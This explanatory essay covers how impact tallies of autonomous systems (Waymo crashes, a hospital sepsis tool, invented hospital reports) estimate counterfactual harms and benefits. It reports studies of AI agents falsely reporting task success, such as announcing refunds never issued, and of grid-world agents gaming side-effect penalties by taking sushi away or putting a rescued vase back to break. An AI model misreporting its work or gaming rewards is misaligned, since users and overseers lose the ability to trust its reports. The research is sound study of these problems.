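# Estimating the counterfactual harms and benefits of an autonomous system's actions, and verifying its impact claims

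## What an impact tally claims

An impact tally is a published count of the harms and benefits that the publisher says an autonomous system's actions have caused or prevented. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a software agent that works through a task alone, chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, publishes such a tally. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 95 percent. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes and that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had about 58. The 3 crashes have dates, locations and police reports,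 but nobody can list the 55 that Waymo says were avoided or identify the people who would have been in them.

The 55 may still be a good estimate, but it is a different sort of claim from the 3 and needs a different sort of evidence.

### Counts and effects

A count is the number of events that happened, while an effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the system had acted differently or been absent. The second of these outcomes, which is unobserved, is called the counterfactual.

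Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the difficulty in a few symbols. Take a single case u, which could be a patient or a car journey. Write Y(u, t) for the outcome if u gets the treatment t, and Y(u, c) for the outcome if the same u gets the alternative c. The effect of t on u is then

Y(u, t) − Y(u, c).

Since u gets either t or c, one of the two terms is always missing. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In a textbook section, *Problem of causal inference*, a patient named Joyce receives the standard treatment and lives another four years. With a new kind of surgery, she would have died after one. We know both outcomes only because the textbook example stipulates them. Joyce's doctors would see only the four years.

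Even when an action's effect seems obvious, we see only one outcome and assume the other. In Holland's example, someone flicks a light switch and the lamp comes on. Concluding that the flick caused this assumes that the lamp would otherwise have stayed off, and we could not assume that if it had been flickering by itself all evening. Similarly, when a driverless car brakes for a child who runs into the road, it prevents a death only if the driver who would otherwise have been there would not have braked in time. A video of the incident can't show that, even if it looks like a video of a prevented death.

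Holland's notation also shows that the effect of t is always relative to a baseline, c, which is the alternative action, policy or state of affairs with which someone compares the system. Changing the baseline changes the effect, even though the recorded events stay the same.

Effects can still be estimated with what Holland called the statistical solution, which uses the average effect over a group instead of the effect in a single case. Some people get t, others get c, and the difference between the two group averages estimates the average effect, provided that the groups are alike in the ways that matter. Waymo's 55 comes from a related method. A benchmark rate is how often an outcome occurs per unit of activity when people (or another system) do the task. Multiplying that rate by the exposure, the amount of activity, gives the expected number of crashes, and Waymo subtracts the crashes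 its own cars had.

So the 55 describes all 271 million miles taken together. Rewording an estimate can obscure this. In an earlier post, Waymo wrote that its cars were "preventing approximately one serious-injury crash every 8 days". The arithmetic is correct, since driving more than 4 million miles a week with roughly 0.2 fewer such crashes per million miles gives about that rate. But the rate is an average and doesn't mean that the cars prevent one crash in each 8-day period.

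### An invented report

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent decide how to treat 1,000 patients with the same disease, which kills half of those who go untreated. A year later, 800 of the patients are alive, and the agent files a one-line report that reads "300 lives saved."

The 800 is a count that anyone with access to the hospital's records could repeat. The 300 is 800 minus the 500 patients who would have lived without treatment, a number that no record contains. The survival rates come from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022). The paper describes two treatments that both raise survival from 50 to 80 percent, although one of them kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. The 300 is a net effect, total benefit minus total harm, so it would be the same for either treatment.

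The strongest support for the figure of 300 would be a randomised trial, a study in which chance decides who gets the treatment and who gets the alternative, so that the two groups differ in other respects only by luck. Suppose the hospital had run one with 2,000 patients, and 800 of the 1,000 treated patients survived, compared with 500 of the 1,000 untreated. The estimated effect would be 30 percentage points, or 300 lives per 1,000 patients.

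Luck still plays a part, and a confidence interval expresses how much. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range that researchers calculate from the data by a method which, over many repetitions of the study, would catch the true value 95 percent of the time. In the imagined trial it runs from about 26 to about 34 percentage points, so "300 lives saved" would more honestly read "somewhere around 260 to 340". (The 95 percent belongs to the method and not to any one result. Waymo explains an interval that excludes zero as 95 percent confidence that the result is not due to chance, which is looser than the definition.)

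An interval of this kind accounts only for chance, not for errors in the baseline. Suppose the agent had no trial and took its 50 percent baseline survival rate from old records of patients who arrived sicker than this year's. If 65 percent of this year's patients would have survived without treatment, the true effect is 150 lives. The calculated interval would still be centered near 300 and about as narrow as before, so it would exclude the true effect. A tally with error bars is still better than one without.

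Even the perfect trial would support only the claim that, on balance, about 300 of the 800 survivors are alive because of the treatment. It would not identify those people, so no survivor could tell whether he or she is one of them.

### What the one-line report leaves open

Anyone who has to act on the invented report needs answers to six questions.

1. Which events did the agent count? Deaths in the hospital give one total and deaths within a year another, and patients whom the agent transferred elsewhere may be in neither.
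2. Compared with what? Against no treatment, 800 survivors means 300 lives saved. If the hospital's doctors would have kept 750 of the same patients alive, then against the doctors it means 50.
3. How did the agent estimate the missing outcome? It might have used a trial, old records, a statistical model or a guess, and the report would look the same.
4. Who else contributed? Nurses gave the drugs and a manufacturer made them. If the agent, the ward and the manufacturer each report 300 lives saved, the reports add up to 900, out of 1,000 patients of whom half would have lived anyway. Settling this is a matter of attribution, which means assigning an outcome, or a share of it, to one of the causes that contributed.
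5. Who did the counting? Here it was the agent whose work the number describes.
6. Who checked? An independent audit is a check by someone who has access to the evidence and does not depend on the claimant. The invented report mentions none.

Real tallies can give just as little detail. Tampa General Hospital (2025), in Florida, announced that its Sepsis Hub had been "instrumental in saving over 700 lives" by November 2025, but gave no comparison or method. The Hub is software, developed with the data company Palantir, that monitors patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By June 2026 the reported number had grown. TechSpot's *A Florida hospital is using Palantir to catch sepsis earlier* (2026) gives 886 lives since August 2022 in the text and 866 in the headline.

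An earlier announcement suggests how such numbers are calculated. In 2023 Tampa General Hospital reported that sepsis mortality had fallen by 3 percent, and equated this with close to 200 lives saved. The estimate appears to come from a before-and-after comparison, which applies the old death rate to the new patients and subtracts the deaths that occurred. Readers also have to work out what "3 percent" means. It surely means three percentage points, in which case 200 lives saved implies about 6,700 sepsis patients, because a 3 percent reduction from an earlier death rate of about one in five would imply more than 33,000.

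A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes made during the same period. According to a case study by Strata Decision Technology (2026), a vendor with its own product to promote, the Tampa hospital also standardised its sepsis care and introduced a "sepsis alert" order, and the number of patients whom staff identified as having sepsis rose significantly from mid-2022. Alerts rose by 33 percent between 2022 and 2023.

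That last change can make it look as though lives were saved when none were. A hospital might have 1,000 sepsis patients one year, of whom 200 die, a rate of 20 percent. The next year staff look harder for sepsis and also find 250 mild cases, all of whom would have recovered unnoticed. Again 200 people die, but now out of 1,250, so the rate falls to 16 percent. At the old rate 250 would have died, so the hospital can report 50 lives saved.

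It is impossible to tell whether anything like this inflates Tampa's figure without knowing the method. The software may well have saved many people. TechSpot describes alerts that go to a rapid response team and antibiotics given within an hour to patients with suspected sepsis. That is a plausible way to prevent deaths, though it depends on the staff as well as the software. Stays are about 30 percent shorter, which could reflect better care or a milder mix of patients.

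Repetition has made the number look firmer than it is. The OECD's *AI System Halves Sepsis Deaths at Florida Hospital* (2026), an entry in a database the OECD hosts, gives "nearly 900 lives" as fact, in text labelled "AI generated" and accompanied by a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Someone who sees the figure there, on a technology site and in a press release has seen the same hospital's count three times. Waymo also does its own counting, but an outsider can redo the calculation because Waymo starts from crash reports that federal rules require it to file, uses methods from peer-reviewed papers, and offers the data for download.

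### Who makes such claims, and what depends on them

Besides vehicle makers and hospitals, banks report fraud losses that their screening software stopped, and armed forces publish tallies for their unmanned systems. The military figures show that even a simple count can be hard to interpret. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) counted the Russian ground robots that Ukrainian units had struck since January. Two months later, Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compared the updated figure with a separate tally by Ukraine's General Staff, which stood at 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. The General Staff's number is smaller even though it covers a longer period, which might be due to different definitions of a hit or different reporting channels.

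Vivdych's headline also reports an effect claimed by Ukraine, that the losses force Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs. Verifying this would require knowing how Russia would have supplied its front line if the robots were intact. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives a number of missions. To estimate how many soldiers' lives those missions saved, an analyst would need to know how many soldiers would have gone instead and what share of them would have died. Some of the trips might never have taken place if a person had to make them.

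The newest impact claims come from AI agents reporting on their own work, and the first thing to check is whether the reported event happened at all. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls it a false success when an agent reports that it completed a task but the system's data show otherwise, as when an agent announces a refund it never issued. In simulated airline and retail customer service, false successes made up 45 to 48 percent of failures. Users often have no way to notice, because the final report is often all they see (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*).

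People use these numbers to decide whether to buy a system and how fast to expand its use. IBTimes UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital* describes the tool as "proven" and moves directly from the hospital's figure to the question of why the technology isn't everywhere. Waymo uses a separate internal process to judge whether a new version is safe enough for the road. But to explain why it doesn't wait until the technology is perfect, it cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which earlier deployment prevented more harm. That argument works only if the cars crash less than the drivers they replace.

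Courts and regulators assess harm one case at a time, where averages help least. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than people do overall, but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. The family points out that a human reader would probably have caught it. The hospital can agree and still deny that it harmed the patient, arguing that using the software was the best policy available and that only outcomes possible under that policy are a fair comparison. The two sides may agree about everything that happened but disagree about what counts as harm.

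## How harm and benefit are defined against what would have happened

The most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off on balance without it. An action benefits a person who would have been worse off without it. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life has benefited the patient. A thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings has harmed the winner, even though the winner is still rich.

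Taken literally, the account gives odd results for omissions. If Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few people would say she harmed him. Richens and colleagues therefore compare an action with a "default action" that the analyst has to specify, such as Alice keeping her clubs or giving a patient a placebo. The default action serves as the baseline, and choosing it is a separate problem.

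### The formulas

Richens and colleagues turn the account into a calculation using a structural causal model, a set of rules for how each measured quantity depends on its causes. The inputs to the rules are other measured quantities, such as the treatment, and noise terms, which represent all unmeasured differences between patients. Once the noise terms have values, the rules determine the outcome. To find a counterfactual, the analyst keeps the patient's noise terms the same, changes the action and applies the rules again.

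The harm that an action did in a single case is then

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum Σ runs over every possible outcome y′. The symbols mean the following:

- a is the action that the system took, and ā is the default action.
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action could not change, such as the patient's age.
- y is the outcome that followed.
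- Y(ā) is the outcome that would have followed the default action.
- M is the structural causal model, and P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y; M) is the probability, according to that model, that the outcome would have been y′, given what did happen.
- U is utility, a number for how good a result is for the person affected.

The "max" picks the larger of zero and the difference in utility, so the formula counts only the alternatives in which the person would have done better. The formula for benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped, so it counts only those in which the person would have done worse.

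Before anyone acts, the outcome y is still unknown. Averaging h and b over the outcomes that might follow gives the expected harm, E[h], and the expected benefit, E[b]. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x; M] − E[h | a, x; M].

The change in expected utility, meaning the average utility under the action minus the average under the default, equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. If someone ends up 5 units better off than under the default, the benefit is 5 and the harm is 0. If they end up 5 units worse off, the benefit is 0 and the harm is 5. In both cases benefit minus harm equals the change in utility, so the averages are equal too.

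When survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the left side is the net effect on survival, which a trial can measure. The right side splits that effect into two numbers that a trial does not measure separately.

### Two treatments with the same net effect

The invented hospital report is based on an example by Richens and colleagues, in which patients can have any of three hidden traits, each independent of the others. Half of the patients are robust and will recover untreated, 40 percent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 percent are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 works on anyone who is not resistant and does nothing to the rest. Treatment 2 cures everyone except the allergic patients, whom it kills.

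Of 1,000 patients, 500 are robust and would live without treatment, and the other 500 would die. Treatment 1 cures 300 of the 500 who would die, or 60 percent, and kills nobody. Treatment 2 cures 400 of them but kills the 200 allergic patients, 100 of whom are robust.

| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with or without treatment | 500 | 400 |
| Lives only with treatment (saved) | 300 | 400 |
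| Lives only without treatment (killed) | 0 | 100 |
| Dies with or without treatment | 200 | 100 |

With either treatment, 800 patients survive, 300 more than would have survived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

For a single patient, the formula usually gives a probability. Someone who dies after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but we can't tell from the death whether they were also robust. The chance that they were is one half, so the harm is 0.5. Adding 0.5 for each of the 200 deaths gives the 100 in the table, but doesn't identify which patients those 100 were.

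That total is correct only if the allergy is equally common among robust patients and the rest. Treatment 2 would kill 200 people who would otherwise have lived if only robust patients had the allergy, and no such people if only the others had it. In all three cases, 800 patients would survive.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose that a flawless randomised trial finds that exactly 50 percent of patients survive untreated and 80 percent survive with a treatment. Per 1,000 patients, let s be the number whom the treatment saves, k the number whom it kills, l the number who live either way and d the number who die either way. The trial supplies two equations:

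l + k = 500 (patients who live without treatment)

l + s = 800 (patients who live with treatment)

Subtracting one from the other gives the net effect, s − k = 300. Because 200 patients die with treatment, k + d = 200. Neither k nor d can be negative, so k is between 0 and 200, and s, which equals k + 300, is between 300 and 500.

Unlike the confidence interval around the net effect, this range would not shrink in a larger trial of the same kind. A trial of a million patients would measure the 50 and the 80 percent more precisely. But even if both figures were exact, every value of k from 0 to 200 would be compatible with them, and the trial would give no reason to prefer one value to another. Counting the people killed would require seeing both outcomes for the same patient, and Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that this is impossible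 even afterwards.

The range is narrow when bad outcomes are rare under the system, because a system cannot have caused more bad outcomes than occurred. The hospital's range is wide because 200 of its patients died. If we treat each Waymo journey like a patient, and the estimate of 58 serious crashes for human drivers is right, Waymo's cars caused at most 3 serious crashes that human drivers would have avoided and prevented between 55 and 58.

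### What would narrow the range

The simplest way to narrow the range is to assume that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity. Then k is zero and s is exactly 300. But Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe such assumptions as untestable in principle, because they concern pairs of outcomes that nobody can observe together. Data can sometimes contradict monotonicity but cannot confirm it.

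Measuring more about each patient can also narrow the possible range of k. Suppose a blood test divides the 1,000 patients into two groups of 500. In the healthier group, 450 would live untreated and 490 would live with treatment. In the sicker group, the numbers are 50 and 310. The totals are still 500 and 800. The treatment can have killed at most 10 people in the healthier group, because only 10 die there with treatment, and at most 50 in the sicker group, because only 50 would have lived without it. The upper limit on k falls from 200 to 60.

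A third source of information is data on people who chose their own treatment. Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue in *Personalized Decision Making* that combining such data with a trial reveals things about individuals that neither source reveals alone. Their best-known example is a hypothetical trial in which 49 percent of men with a deadly disease survive with a drug and 21 percent survive without it. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from 0 to 210 of every 1,000 men.

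Outside the trial, 700 of every 1,000 men choose the drug, and 490 of them live. According to the trial, only 490 would live if all 1,000 took it. The men who choose the drug already account for all of those survivors, so none of the 300 who decline it would have survived taking it. Of those 300, 210 live. According to the trial, only 210 of the 1,000 would live if nobody took the drug, so nobody who chose it would have lived without it. If all 1,000 took the drug, it would save 490 men and kill 210.

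The reasoning requires the men in the trial to resemble the men outside it. Exact answers are also rare. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, note that this one depends on men who are remarkably good at avoiding whichever option would certainly kill them. More often the extra data only narrow the range. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, take the same trial, suppose less extreme data on what people choose, and calculate the following limits per 1,000 patients:

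| Information or assumption | Benefited | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 280 to 490 | 0 to 210 |
| Trial and data on people's own choices | 280 to 440 | 0 to 160 |
| The same data, if treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery | 280 to 395 | 0 to 115 |
| The same data, if treatment never stops anyone recovering who otherwise would have | 280 | 0 |

A treatment that lowers nobody's chance of recovery could still harm up to 115 people because these models, unlike those of Richens and colleagues, leave some of the outcome to chance even after every cause has its value. Suppose a pill is useless, and each patient has a 50 percent chance of recovery with or without it. Each patient's outcomes with and without the pill are then like two separate coin tosses. A quarter of the patients fail to recover with the pill but would have recovered without it, and another quarter do the reverse,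 so on this definition the pill harms 250 people in 1,000 and benefits another 250.

### Objections to the definition

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. The paper's own definition considers every alternative action and counts an action as harmful when it causes a result below some acceptable level. If the acceptable level is a cure, treatment 2 causes all 200 deaths that follow it, including those of patients the disease would have killed anyway. Treatment 1 causes 160 deaths, because 160 of the 200 patients who die after it would have survived with treatment 2.

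Richens and colleagues reply that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for those 160 patients, not harmful. In medicine, a drug's harms are usually stated relative to a placebo. Both definitions are coherent, but a reader who saw only "160 deaths caused" or "0 deaths caused" could not tell that the two figures describe the same treatment.

A different objection would stand even if doctors somehow knew how every patient would respond to every option. Sawant and Stensrud show that ranking treatments by how many people they harm can go in a circle. The smallest illustration needs three treatments and three types of patient:

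| Patient type | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Recovers | Dies | Disabled |
| Type 2 | Dies | Disabled | Recovers |
| Type 3 | Disabled | Recovers | Dies |

With 100 patients of each type, switching from A to B makes types 2 and 3 better off and type 1 worse off, so it benefits 200 people and harms 100. Switching from B to C also benefits 200 and harms 100, and so does switching from C back to A. A hospital that switched treatments whenever doing so benefited more people than it harmed would never stop switching, but its overall results would stay the same, since each treatment produces 100 recoveries, 100 disabilities and 100 deaths.

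Sawant and Stensrud give a tuberculosis example with invented figures. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of the patients worse off than no treatment would.

Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that the circle cannot arise when the only outcomes are death and survival, and that it depends on counting a small harm the same as a large one. Richens and colleagues weight each harm by its size in utility, which prevents the circle. If a switch is worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, their theorem implies that every worthwhile switch raises expected utility. Expected utility cannot rise at every step of a circle that ends where it began. The objection therefore applies mainly to tallies that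 count how many people are harmed but not how badly.

The drawback of weighing harms by size is that someone has to choose the weights. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, but they also show that the ranking can depend on this choice. With one set of weights, strong antibiotics rank first, weak ones second and no treatment last. Another set reverses this ranking, even though both sets put the outcomes in the same order from best to worst.

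### Whether decisions need counterfactual harm

Mueller and Pearl believe that treatment decisions should weigh the probability of benefit against the probability of harm. Dawid and Senn defend the ordinary rule of treating when the average effect is positive. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) define harm in a way that fits this ordinary rule. A treatment does "interventionist harm" when people with the same measurable features do worse on average with it than with the alternative. An experiment can establish this without any claim about what would have happened to a particular person.

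The two approaches lead to different decisions when someone gives more weight to deaths caused than to deaths prevented. Suppose a hospital gives each death it causes the same weight as five deaths it prevents. Treatment 2 saves 400 patients and kills 100, and since 5 × 100 is more than 400, the hospital would withhold it if there were no other treatment. Then 500 patients would die instead of 200. Sarvet and Stensrud state that when policy-makers follow such rules, more people will usually die.

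A defender of the rule can answer that killing is worse than failing to save, and that many people would accept some extra deaths to avoid it. Sarvet and Stensrud respond that no patient will ever learn which group they were in, so nobody could check from the results whether the policy had achieved its aim. The objection is strongest for public policy, where the people who bear the extra deaths have not agreed to that weighting.

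Mueller and Pearl meant their example of the men and the drug to show that some harms don't show up in averages. On average the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points, yet it would kill 210 men in 1,000. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that what a man would choose for himself is also a measurable feature. Among men who would decline the drug, it lowers survival from 70 percent to zero, which is interventionist harm. They prove that trial data and data on people's choices together establish that a treatment does some counterfactual harm if and only if they also establish interventionist harm in an identifiable group.

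The proof covers only harm that the data can establish, so it does not help a doctor choose between treatments 1 and 2. Their trial results are identical, and neither approach could distinguish them using those results alone. An interventionist would look for a test that predicts which patients will do badly. With an allergy test, the hospital could give treatment 2 to the 800 patients without the allergy, all of whom would live, and treatment 1 to the other 200, of whom 160 would live. A total of 960 patients would survive instead of 800, and this comparison does not require counting the patients killed.

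Richens and colleagues think counterfactual harm is still worth calculating. In a model fitted to trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, they found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90 percent and the treatment's effect by only 2 percent. The harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to different doses.

Critics also complain that the ranges are too wide to guide decisions. Watson and Beckers answer that a decision requires only a low enough upper limit on harm. If one person harmed counts as much as three who benefit, the drug in their example is worth giving when it harms fewer than 140 people in 1,000. The upper limits of 210 and 160 are too high to show this, but the limit of 115 is low enough for anyone who accepts the assumption behind it. By the same rule, the hospital's treatment is worth giving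 if k is below 150. The trial alone shows only that k is at most 200, but the blood test lowers that limit to 60.

### Separate columns for deaths caused and prevented

On the counterfactual view, a tally can list deaths caused and deaths prevented separately, but a trial can give only a range for each. For the hospital, the ranges are 0 to 200 caused and 300 to 500 prevented, and each additional death caused requires one more prevented. A publisher who reports "0 caused, 300 prevented" has assumed that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, and the tally should include that assumption.

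On the interventionist view, the tally should report the net effect for each group that anyone can identify in advance. In the drug example, the tally for men would be 490 fewer deaths among those who would choose the drug and 210 more among those who would decline it. Readers can act on this breakdown, and an experiment could check it.

An AI agent might use its own internal model of its surroundings to estimate what would happen with and without its action. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an agent's behaviour alone does not reveal how harmful it believes its decisions to be, so an auditor would need access to the agent's internal model.

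Mixing the two views leads to counting the same deaths twice. Suppose a hospital's trial shows that treatment 2 saved 300 lives on net, and investigators conclude that it killed 100 patients who would otherwise have lived. The net figure already subtracts those 100 deaths, so the treatment prevented 400 deaths and caused 100. Subtracting the 100 from the 300 would wrongly give 200, because it would count those deaths a second time.

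## Choosing what the system is compared with

The hospital's figure of 300 lives saved and the ranges for deaths caused and prevented are all relative to a baseline of "no treatment". No trial can show whether that is the right baseline, because a trial only measures the difference between the options its designers chose to compare.

### One patient, four baselines

Suppose an AI agent chooses an antibiotic for a patient with a severe infection. The drug cures her but damages her kidneys, and she lives for another 12 years. Suppose we also know how long she would have lived otherwise, though in practice nobody would.

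| Baseline | Years she would have lived | Effect of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her health before the infection | 20 | 8 years lost |
| No treatment | 0 | 12 years gained |
| The drug that the doctor on duty would have chosen | 15 | 3 years lost |
| The best drug available | 18 | 6 years lost |

The agent rescued the patient compared with leaving her untreated, and harmed her compared with letting the doctor choose. Both statements are true, but only the second comparison helps the hospital decide who should choose antibiotics.

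If the baseline is a patient's health before she got an infection, the harm from the infection is wrongly attributed to the agent. Before-and-after comparisons such as Tampa General's use the same kind of baseline for a whole hospital, comparing it with its own earlier state.

"No action" can mean that the world stands still or that everyone else carries on without the system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the second meaning. In its simplest example, people gradually move a small artificial world towards the state they like best. Leaving that world as it is would be worth about 4.1 units to them, and their further improvements add about 3.7, so the baseline without an agent is about 7.8. An agent that achieved 6 would do 1.9 better than a frozen world but leave people 1.8 worse off than if they had never deployed it.

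To show how bad such a shortfall is, Marklund and colleagues add another reference point, the value of a world whose state is unrelated to what people want. In the example that value is 0, so the agent would have destroyed 1.8 of the 7.8 units that people stood to lose, or 23 percent. A household robot that knocks over a vase also leaves people worse off than having no robot, but they lose only a tiny fraction of what they have to lose.

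Theoretical work on AI often uses the best available action as its baseline. Marklund and colleagues object that this baseline cannot separate useful systems from damaging ones, because a system can fall short of the best action and still do a lot of good. By this standard, even the doctor's choice counts as a loss of 3 years for the patient. The comparison is more useful to engineers who want to improve the agent than to anyone deciding whether to use it.

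A comparison with "a person" needs to specify which person. The doctor on duty, a specialist in infections and a doctor with access to other software might each have chosen a different drug. Comparisons between machines can be just as ambiguous. AI researchers sometimes define zero as the score of an agent that acts at random. Marklund and colleagues point out that such an agent would change almost nothing in the building game Minecraft but could wreck a more fragile environment, so a score above zero means different things in different environments.

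### The car that steers into a fence

Sometimes the parties disagree about which alternatives the system had. Beckers and colleagues imagine an autonomous car on a highway that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over after an alert, so the car does not alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence and injures him. A collision would have injured Bob and the other driver much more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, and nobody would have been hurt.

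Beckers and colleagues give Bob's outcome a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the car. On the simple counterfactual account, steering into the fence benefited him by 0.5 compared with driving on. If he is right that he would have avoided a crash after an alert, steering into the fence harmed him by 0.5 compared with alerting him.

Their own definition has three conditions:

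- The person's outcome is worse than a default level of well-being, which the analyst has to choose.
- There is a specific alternative such that taking the action, rather than that alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- For "strict harm", the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

Suppose the default is that Bob is unhurt and that the car could only drive on into a collision or steer into the fence. The definition's test of causation lets the analyst change the action while holding some other facts as they were. If we hold fixed the fact that the two cars never touched and take away the swerve, Bob escapes unhurt. The swerve therefore caused his injury, and the car harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because driving on would have ended in the worse crash. The manufacturer can admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

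If we add "alert Bob" to the list of actions, and he is as good a driver as he believes, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right. Researchers could test the factual part of the dispute by measuring how many drivers in a simulator avoid the crash with 8 seconds' warning. But they could not measure whether a manufacturer may leave out an option most drivers are too slow to use, or whether a manoeuvre that endangers oncoming traffic should count as an option.

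The default level matters as much as the list of actions. If the default were 0.5 instead of 1, Bob's outcome would no longer be below it, and the car would not have harmed him, no matter which alternative actions were considered. Beckers and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage. They think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

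An impact tally could record the incident as one injury caused, as two severe injuries prevented, or as both. Readers need the list of alternatives and the default to interpret any of these entries.

### Systems that act many times

A self-driving car makes thousands of choices on a trip, and each one changes the situation in which it makes the next. "No action" could mean doing nothing from the start of the trip or doing nothing only at the current choice. Researchers encountered this problem when they tried to train AI agents to avoid side effects, the unnecessary damage an agent does while carrying out its task.

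Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, trained simple agents in small grid worlds. At each step t, the agent received

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that followed, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state. The function d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. One version of d measured how much harder it had become, on average, to reach other states. The penalty was meant for training, but tallying the effects of repeated actions also requires choosing a baseline s′.

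**Starting state.** The baseline can be the world as it was when the agent began. In one of the grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the diner eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so with two of the three versions of d, the agent took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty. A tally with this baseline would count the diner's meal as a harm and credit the agent with preventing it.

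**Inaction.** The baseline can instead be the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. This baseline causes trouble in another grid world, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back, because it would have broken without the agent. An agent with no penalty nearly always left the vase safe.

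A tally of an agent's effects can also hide a harm. Suppose an agent saves a patient in March who would otherwise have died, then kills the same patient in May. Compared with a world in which the agent never acted, the patient has gained two months of life, so the tally shows a benefit and leaves out the killing.

**Stepwise inaction.** The baseline can also be the state that would have followed if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one. Compared with leaving the vase on the floor, putting it back on the belt is clearly destructive, and none of the agents with this baseline did so. The killing in May would also count. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), which builds directly on the earlier work, still uses stepwise inaction because this baseline counts the effects of each action only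 once and gives an agent that does nothing a penalty of zero.

Stepwise inaction overlooks delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted further, so the comparison doesn't attribute the breakage to any single action. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, with the agent inactive in both, and compare the results.

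### Credit for averting a danger that the system created

Simulating the future leaves some problems unsolved. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. It has to open the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the agent closes the door behind it.

One concern about stepwise inaction is that it gives the agent no reason to close the door. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whatever it does next, and from then on the vase breaks by default. A tally that also counts benefits has the opposite problem, because it credits the agent with saving the vase when it closes the door.

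| How the tally compares | Opening the door | Closing the door | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip, against never acting | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | No effect |
| Each action, with delayed effects | 1 vase broken | 1 vase saved | 1 caused, 1 prevented |
| Each action, immediate effects only | No effect | 1 vase saved | 1 prevented |

An agent that opened and closed the door 100 times could report saving 100 vases, even though there was only one vase and it would have been safe if the agent had stayed at home.

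Driving produces the same error on a larger scale. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues note that at almost any point on a winding road, a car will crash if its driver stops doing anything. Against a baseline of stepwise inaction, a driving system is therefore credited with preventing 60 crashes on a road with 60 bends. But the car is on that road only because the system drove it there. A system that follows other cars too closely and then brakes hard would also get credit for avoiding collisions that a careful driver would never have come near.

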